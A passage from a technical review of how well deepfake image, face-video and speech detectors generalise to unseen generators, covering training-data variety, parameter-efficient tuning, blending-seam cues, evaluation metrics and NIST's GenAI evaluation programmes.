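| NPR | 77.8 | 55.4 |
| Co-SPY | 74.5 | 50.4 |
| D3 | 91.1 | 65.9 |
| AIDE | 81.3 | 85.2 |

Four of the five detectors got worse with far more varied data. Swin-T, a standard network not designed to detect fakes, reached 89.7% on the same images. Many specialised detectors look for one kind of trace, and Qin and colleagues suggest that this trace becomes useless when many generators don't leave it. Poor training settings may also have contributed. A score of 50.4% is no better than guessing, and Castaneda and colleagues had already shown how much the learning rate can change such results.

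To build their detector, GAPL, Qin and colleagues first train a small classifier on images from only three generators. They extract 64 typical patterns, called prototypes, from its internal features. They then train on the large set, describing each image as a weighted mixture of the prototypes and using a method called LoRA to make small adjustments to CLIP's weights. Without prototypes, CLIP scored 60.1% when frozen and 88.5% with LoRA. The full design scored 95.5%, so most of the gain came from letting the pre-trained network adapt. Park and Owens likewise found that freezing the pre-trained network consistently lowered performance.

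Across six benchmarks, GAPL averaged 90.4%, against 86.9% for the Community Forensics detector, which was trained on about ten times as many images. However, the supplement to the GAPL paper shows that only 29 of the 55 test subsets come from completely unseen generators. On Chameleon, a set of realistic internet images whose generators are unknown, GAPL scored 71.0%, below the Community Forensics detector's 77.5%.

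The detector B-Free, trained on images from a single generator, averaged 85.0% on the same six benchmarks. Its developers made the fakes with an inpainting model, which redraws parts of an existing picture, so that the detector couldn't identify fakes by their subject matter. With this carefully built training set, B-Free did nearly as well as GAPL, which was trained on thousands of generators, although B-Free also examines images at a higher resolution.

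### Balancing speech from many sources

In *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, Huang, Mao and Qian (2025) report a similar experiment on speech in which they also varied the genuine recordings. They generated up to 40,000 fakes with each of 16 speech generators. They trained detectors on different numbers of generators, using different shares of the fakes from each, and tested them on ten other collections. The best overall result came from training on all 16 generators with 2,500 fakes each. In a parallel experiment, training on an eighth of the data from each of eight sources of genuine speech beat training on all the data from one source.

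When datasets are combined, the largest ones dominate the training. A detector trained only on ASVspoof 2019 had an average equal error rate of 12.1% across ten test sets. Pooling twelve datasets, 6,400 hours in all, lowered it to 3.3%. Huang, Mao and Qian then kept at most 100 fakes from each combination of speech source and generator, which cut the training data to 40 hours of speech and gave an error rate of 3.4%.

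Two of the ten test sets come from collections that are also in the training pool. On the other eight, training on 40 hours of balanced speech transferred as well as training on 6,400 hours of unbalanced speech, with both averaging 4.0% error. The best method kept all the data but drew on the small collections more often during training, which lowered the average error on those eight sets to 2.9%.

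They also trained a larger model on a new 12,000-hour pool and tested it on nine commercial speech services. It caught 96.0% of the fakes on average, but only 87.3% of those from Qwen3 and 86.3% of those from ElevenLabs. An earlier detector trained on 74,000 hours without balancing caught 39.9% of the Qwen3 fakes. The test contained only fake speech, so it didn't measure how often either detector flags genuine recordings.

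### Scaling up face data

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Deepfake Detection*, assembled ScaleDF, with 5.8 million real images from 51 face datasets and 8.8 million fakes from 102 methods. They trained on up to 46 of the real sources and 88 of the methods, and tested on the remainder and on six existing benchmarks. The average error fell along a smooth curve as they added methods:

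1 − AUC ≈ 0.618 / *N*^0.375,

where *N* is the number of methods. Doubling the number of methods reduces the error by about 23%. A similar curve for the real sources gives a reduction of about 28% per doubling. Researchers usually count generators when they describe how varied a training set is, but here the variety of real faces mattered at least as much.

The number of images mattered little. With all sources and methods in use, the average AUC was 0.886. It fell to 0.879 when training used a tenth of the real images, and to 0.876 when it used a tenth of the fakes. The fitted curve for the total number of images levels off at 0.888, so adding more images from the same sources would improve the AUC very little.

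Wang and Cai's team estimate that an average AUC of 0.95 would require about 300 real sources or 700 methods, although their published constants give just over 800 methods. They fitted the curves to far fewer, 32 sources and 64 methods. The forecast also assumes that future methods will resemble present ones about as much as present ones resemble each other.

Simple changes to the training images can improve transfer as much as a large expansion of the training data. Without them, the average AUC was 0.818. Compressing images at random during training raised it to 0.878, and adding other distortions raised it to 0.886.

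Adding ScaleDF data doesn't help every detector. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) describes a single detector for several kinds of fake image. When its developers added about 14 million ScaleDF images to their 2.3 million face forgeries, its relative AUC on deepfakes fell by 4.9%. ScaleDF then made up about 86% of the face data, the kind of imbalance that Huang, Mao and Qian found harmful in speech.

### Adjusting 0.03% of a network

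*Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2025) describes GenD, a deepfake detector trained only on FaceForensics++, the same videos used to train much older detectors. One version is built on CLIP's image network, which has about 300 million parameters.

A network like this contains normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them and then apply a learned multiplier and offset to each. GenD's training adjusts only those multipliers and offsets and a simple classifier at the end, which together make up about 0.03% of the parameters. The rest keep their pre-trained values.

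As a control, Yermakov and colleagues froze all of CLIP and trained only the final classifier, which gave an average AUC of 76.0 (out of 100) over 14 other datasets. Adjusting the normalisation layers as well raised the average to 90.3. Adding two training terms that draw items of the same class together and spread the features evenly raised it to 91.2. Two other pre-trained networks started at 70.7 and 74.9 and finished at 91.4 and 91.6, so the choice of network made little difference once the normalisation layers could adapt.

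Adjusting more of the network made transfer worse. With LoRA at its smallest setting, the training AUC reached 99.99 within two passes over the data, while the validation score never improved after the first pass. LoRA had provided most of GAPL's gain, but GAPL was trained on half a million images from thousands of generators. A small training set with four manipulation methods probably can't support as many adjustable parameters.

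Yermakov and colleagues found that the FaceForensics++ validation videos did not help them choose a model, because every version soon scored well on them. They therefore built a validation set from Celeb-DF++, FFIW and two releases of DeepSpeak, which are four of the 14 test datasets. No test video appears in the validation set, but the choice of model and settings still benefited from labelled fakes from the same four datasets. The table separates these four from the other ten, with averages calculated from the published AUCs.

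| Detector | Ten datasets not used for validation | Four datasets also used for validation | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on frozen CLIP | 78.5 | 69.7 | 76.0 |
| Forensics Adapter | 91.7 | 80.2 | 88.4 |
| Effort | 92.2 | 79.4 | 88.5 |
| GenD with CLIP | 93.1 | 86.3 | 91.2 |

GenD leads Effort by 6.9 points on the four datasets and by 0.9 on the other ten. The four include the two newest collections, where detectors have more room to improve, so the validation set may not explain the whole difference. GenD's lead over frozen CLIP is large in both groups, so the effect of tuning is much more certain than GenD's lead over its rivals.

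GenD also has trouble with some recent fakes. Its three versions scored between 77.7 and 79.4 on DeepSpeak 2.0, a 2025 dataset, which were their lowest results on any of the 14 datasets.

### Pairing each fake with its source

FaceForensics++ includes the real video from which each fake was made. To test whether training on these pairs helps transfer, Yermakov and colleagues drew 20 paired and 20 unpaired training sets from it. All had the same real videos and the same number of fakes. In the paired sets, every fake shared its background with one of the real videos, and in the unpaired sets none did.

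Detectors trained on unpaired videos reached a high training score sooner than those trained on real videos paired with their fakes, but scored lower on validation. When a real video and its fake show the same room, clothes and lighting, the detector can't use these to tell them apart, so it has to use traces of the manipulation. Yermakov and colleagues saw the same pattern with other networks and training sets. They plot the main comparison on the validation set drawn from the four other collections, so it measures transfer to those four but not to all 14.

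Park and Owens tested a different kind of pairing. They generated images from captions of real photographs, then trained detectors on these fakes together with either the original photographs or real images from other datasets. Using the original photographs made only a marginal difference. An image generated from a caption shares the photograph's subject but not its background, camera noise or compression. The result therefore suggests that matching subjects is unimportant when the fakes are varied enough, but it doesn't show whether matching everything except the manipulation would help.

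### A 2019 training set against a 2025 one

Yermakov and colleagues also trained their detector separately on FaceForensics++ (2019), FFIW (2021) and DeepSpeak 2.0 (2025), and tested each version on datasets from 2019 to 2025. The version trained on DeepSpeak did well on its own test videos but poorly on older collections such as Celeb-DF. The version trained on FaceForensics++ did as well or better on most datasets, including many recent ones.

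This comparison doesn't isolate age, because the three collections also differ in their methods, their real videos and the way the fakes relate to them. In a later paper, *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026), Yermakov, Cech and colleagues looked for the reason. Whichever program made the face, most fakes in these collections end with blending, the step that leaves a seam. Each pixel of the result is

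*m* × face + (1 − *m*) × background,

where *m* falls from 1 inside the face to 0 outside it.

One experiment replaced the fakes in nine test sets with self-blended images to test whether detectors look for the seam. A self-blended image combines a real photograph with a slightly altered copy of itself, so it has a seam but no generated content. A version of GenD trained only on FaceForensics++ still averaged 97.6 on these test sets.

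A similar detector was then trained on FaceForensics++ plus 720 self-blended images. Labelling these images fake raised its average AUC over 15 datasets from 89.3 to 91.1. Labelling them real, which taught the detector to ignore seams, lowered it to 82.8. The seam is therefore an important cue, but a detector trained to ignore it still does much better than chance.

The same paper tests the 2025 data more directly. The detector averaged 67.6 on other datasets when trained on DeepSpeak 2.0. When Yermakov and colleagues kept DeepSpeak's real videos but replaced its fakes with self-blended images, the average rose to 90.0. The same change to FFIW raised the average from 81.5 to 91.7. DeepSpeak's real videos were good training material, but the detector learned cues from its fakes that other datasets lack.

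Detectors trained on FaceForensics++ transfer well to later collections partly because researchers kept building collections of pasted faces. Relying on the seam around a pasted face can also cause false alarms. Brightening the faces in real videos by 10%, with a sharp edge, was enough for GenD to separate those videos from unedited ones with an AUC above 96, although the edit used no AI.

### Whether old data are to blame

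Several of these results are evidence against the idea that detectors transfer poorly mainly because their training data are old. GenD and the classifier on frozen CLIP were trained on the same 2019 videos, but their averages differ by 15 points, so some of the drop in performance that seemed to come from the dataset came from how researchers used it.

Newer training data don't reliably help either. Wang and Cai's team trained the same kind of detector on several collections and tested each detector on the other collections. On the five test sets used for both, training on ForgeryNet (2021) gave an average AUC of 0.778, compared with 0.669 for DF40 (2024). ForgeryNet has fewer forgery methods than DF40 (15 compared with 40), but its real training images come from four sources, while DF40's come from one. Wang and Cai's team attribute DF40's poor result to this lack of variety in the real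 images.

Removing FaceForensics++ from ScaleDF's training data took away only one of 46 real sources and four of 88 methods, but the AUC on Celeb-DF fell from 0.915 to 0.868. Scores on the newest test sets hardly changed.

The same experiment supports a narrower criticism of old data. If a detector has to train on something like FaceForensics++ to recognise the fakes of 2019, it probably has to train on something like the fakes of 2026 to recognise those. Pairing and tuning can't supply a trace that the training data don't contain. The age of the data matters when the technology has changed, but among collections of pasted faces, the variety of the data, how the fakes were made and how the network was tuned seem to matter more.

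### Changes to the tests

An average over many unseen datasets can hide a serious weakness. Forensics Adapter and Effort average 88.4 and 88.5 over GenD's 14 test datasets, but they score 72.8 and 64.4 on DeepSpeak 2.0, so Forensics Adapter is the better choice for a platform that receives many fakes like DeepSpeak's. Jia and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a detector by its weakest relevant condition, where a condition is a combination of generator, subject matter and processing. Researchers need to choose these conditions before testing, because anyone can lower a detector's worst score by adding a harder dataset.

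The easiest way to get scores on unseen data from existing datasets is to leave out one generator or dataset at a time, as Fomin did with malicious prompts, as long as the held-out part is truly separate from the training data. Researchers should also report results for seen and unseen generators separately. GAPL's overall average, for example, combines the two.

Researchers also need to fix the decision threshold before the test. Huang, Mao and Qian found that adding sources of genuine speech lowered the equal error rate but could reduce accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Adding generators reliably improved that accuracy but affected the equal error rate less consistently. Which training set looks better can therefore depend on the metric.

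They combine the equal error rate and the error at the fixed threshold into their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the smaller of the two. A detector with an equal error rate of 2% that gets 40% of recordings wrong at the fixed threshold would score 3.8%, which hides the failure that would matter most to its users. Reporting the two errors separately avoids this.

### Official evaluation programmes

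Dolhansky and colleagues point out that a team that releases a dataset and a detector together knows exactly how it made the fakes, which can bias the results. Their competition avoided this by testing detectors on hidden clips. But a hidden test set becomes outdated like any other, so organisers also need a supply of new fakes.

In the GenAI programme run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), some teams enter generators and others enter detectors, which are tested on the generators' output. The 2024 pilot used human-written and machine-written summaries of groups of articles. According to NIST's results report, some generators fooled most of the detectors, while some detectors recognised the output of almost every generator. Detectors improved over the rounds, but this may partly reflect which teams stayed in, as the number of organisations entering detectors fell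 from 11 in the first round to eight in the second and seven in the third.

Besides AUC, NIST uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a detector gives and the correct answer (1 for machine-made, 0 for human). Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25. Suppose a detector gives every machine text 0.95 and every human text 0.90. Its AUC is 1, the maximum, because AUC depends only on how the scores rank the texts. But on equal numbers of each, its Brier score is about 0.41, worse than answering 0.5 every time, because the human texts score far too high.

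NIST's *GenAI Image Discriminators Evalplan* (2025) uses the same arrangement for images. Detector teams receive the generator teams' images only after NIST has reviewed and approved them, so nobody can train on them beforehand. Detector teams run their detectors themselves and submit the scores to a leaderboard. This safeguard is weaker than the one in the 2020 competition, where the organisers ran the code, because teams can look at the test images and adjust their detectors between submissions.

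These programmes require a lot of work. NIST (2025) counted 48 valid generator submissions from six teams in the text pilot and 348 detector submissions from 11 teams. A test with hidden videos costs more per item, since someone has to film or collect each video.

Other organisers have concentrated on variety. According to Jia and colleagues, a 2026 contest at the computer-vision workshop NTIRE combined images from 42 generators with 36 kinds of processing. They also describe the SAFE Image Authenticity Challenge, in which entrants have to recognise wholly synthetic images and find the altered part of others.

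NIST scheduled its next text challenge and a new one on image watermarks for October 2026, with image and audio challenges to follow. The *GenAI Text Challenge Evaluation Plan* adds a third kind of entrant, the prompter, who writes instructions for a language model instead of building one. Including prompters can show whether changing the instructions defeats detectors, as changing the settings did in RAID.
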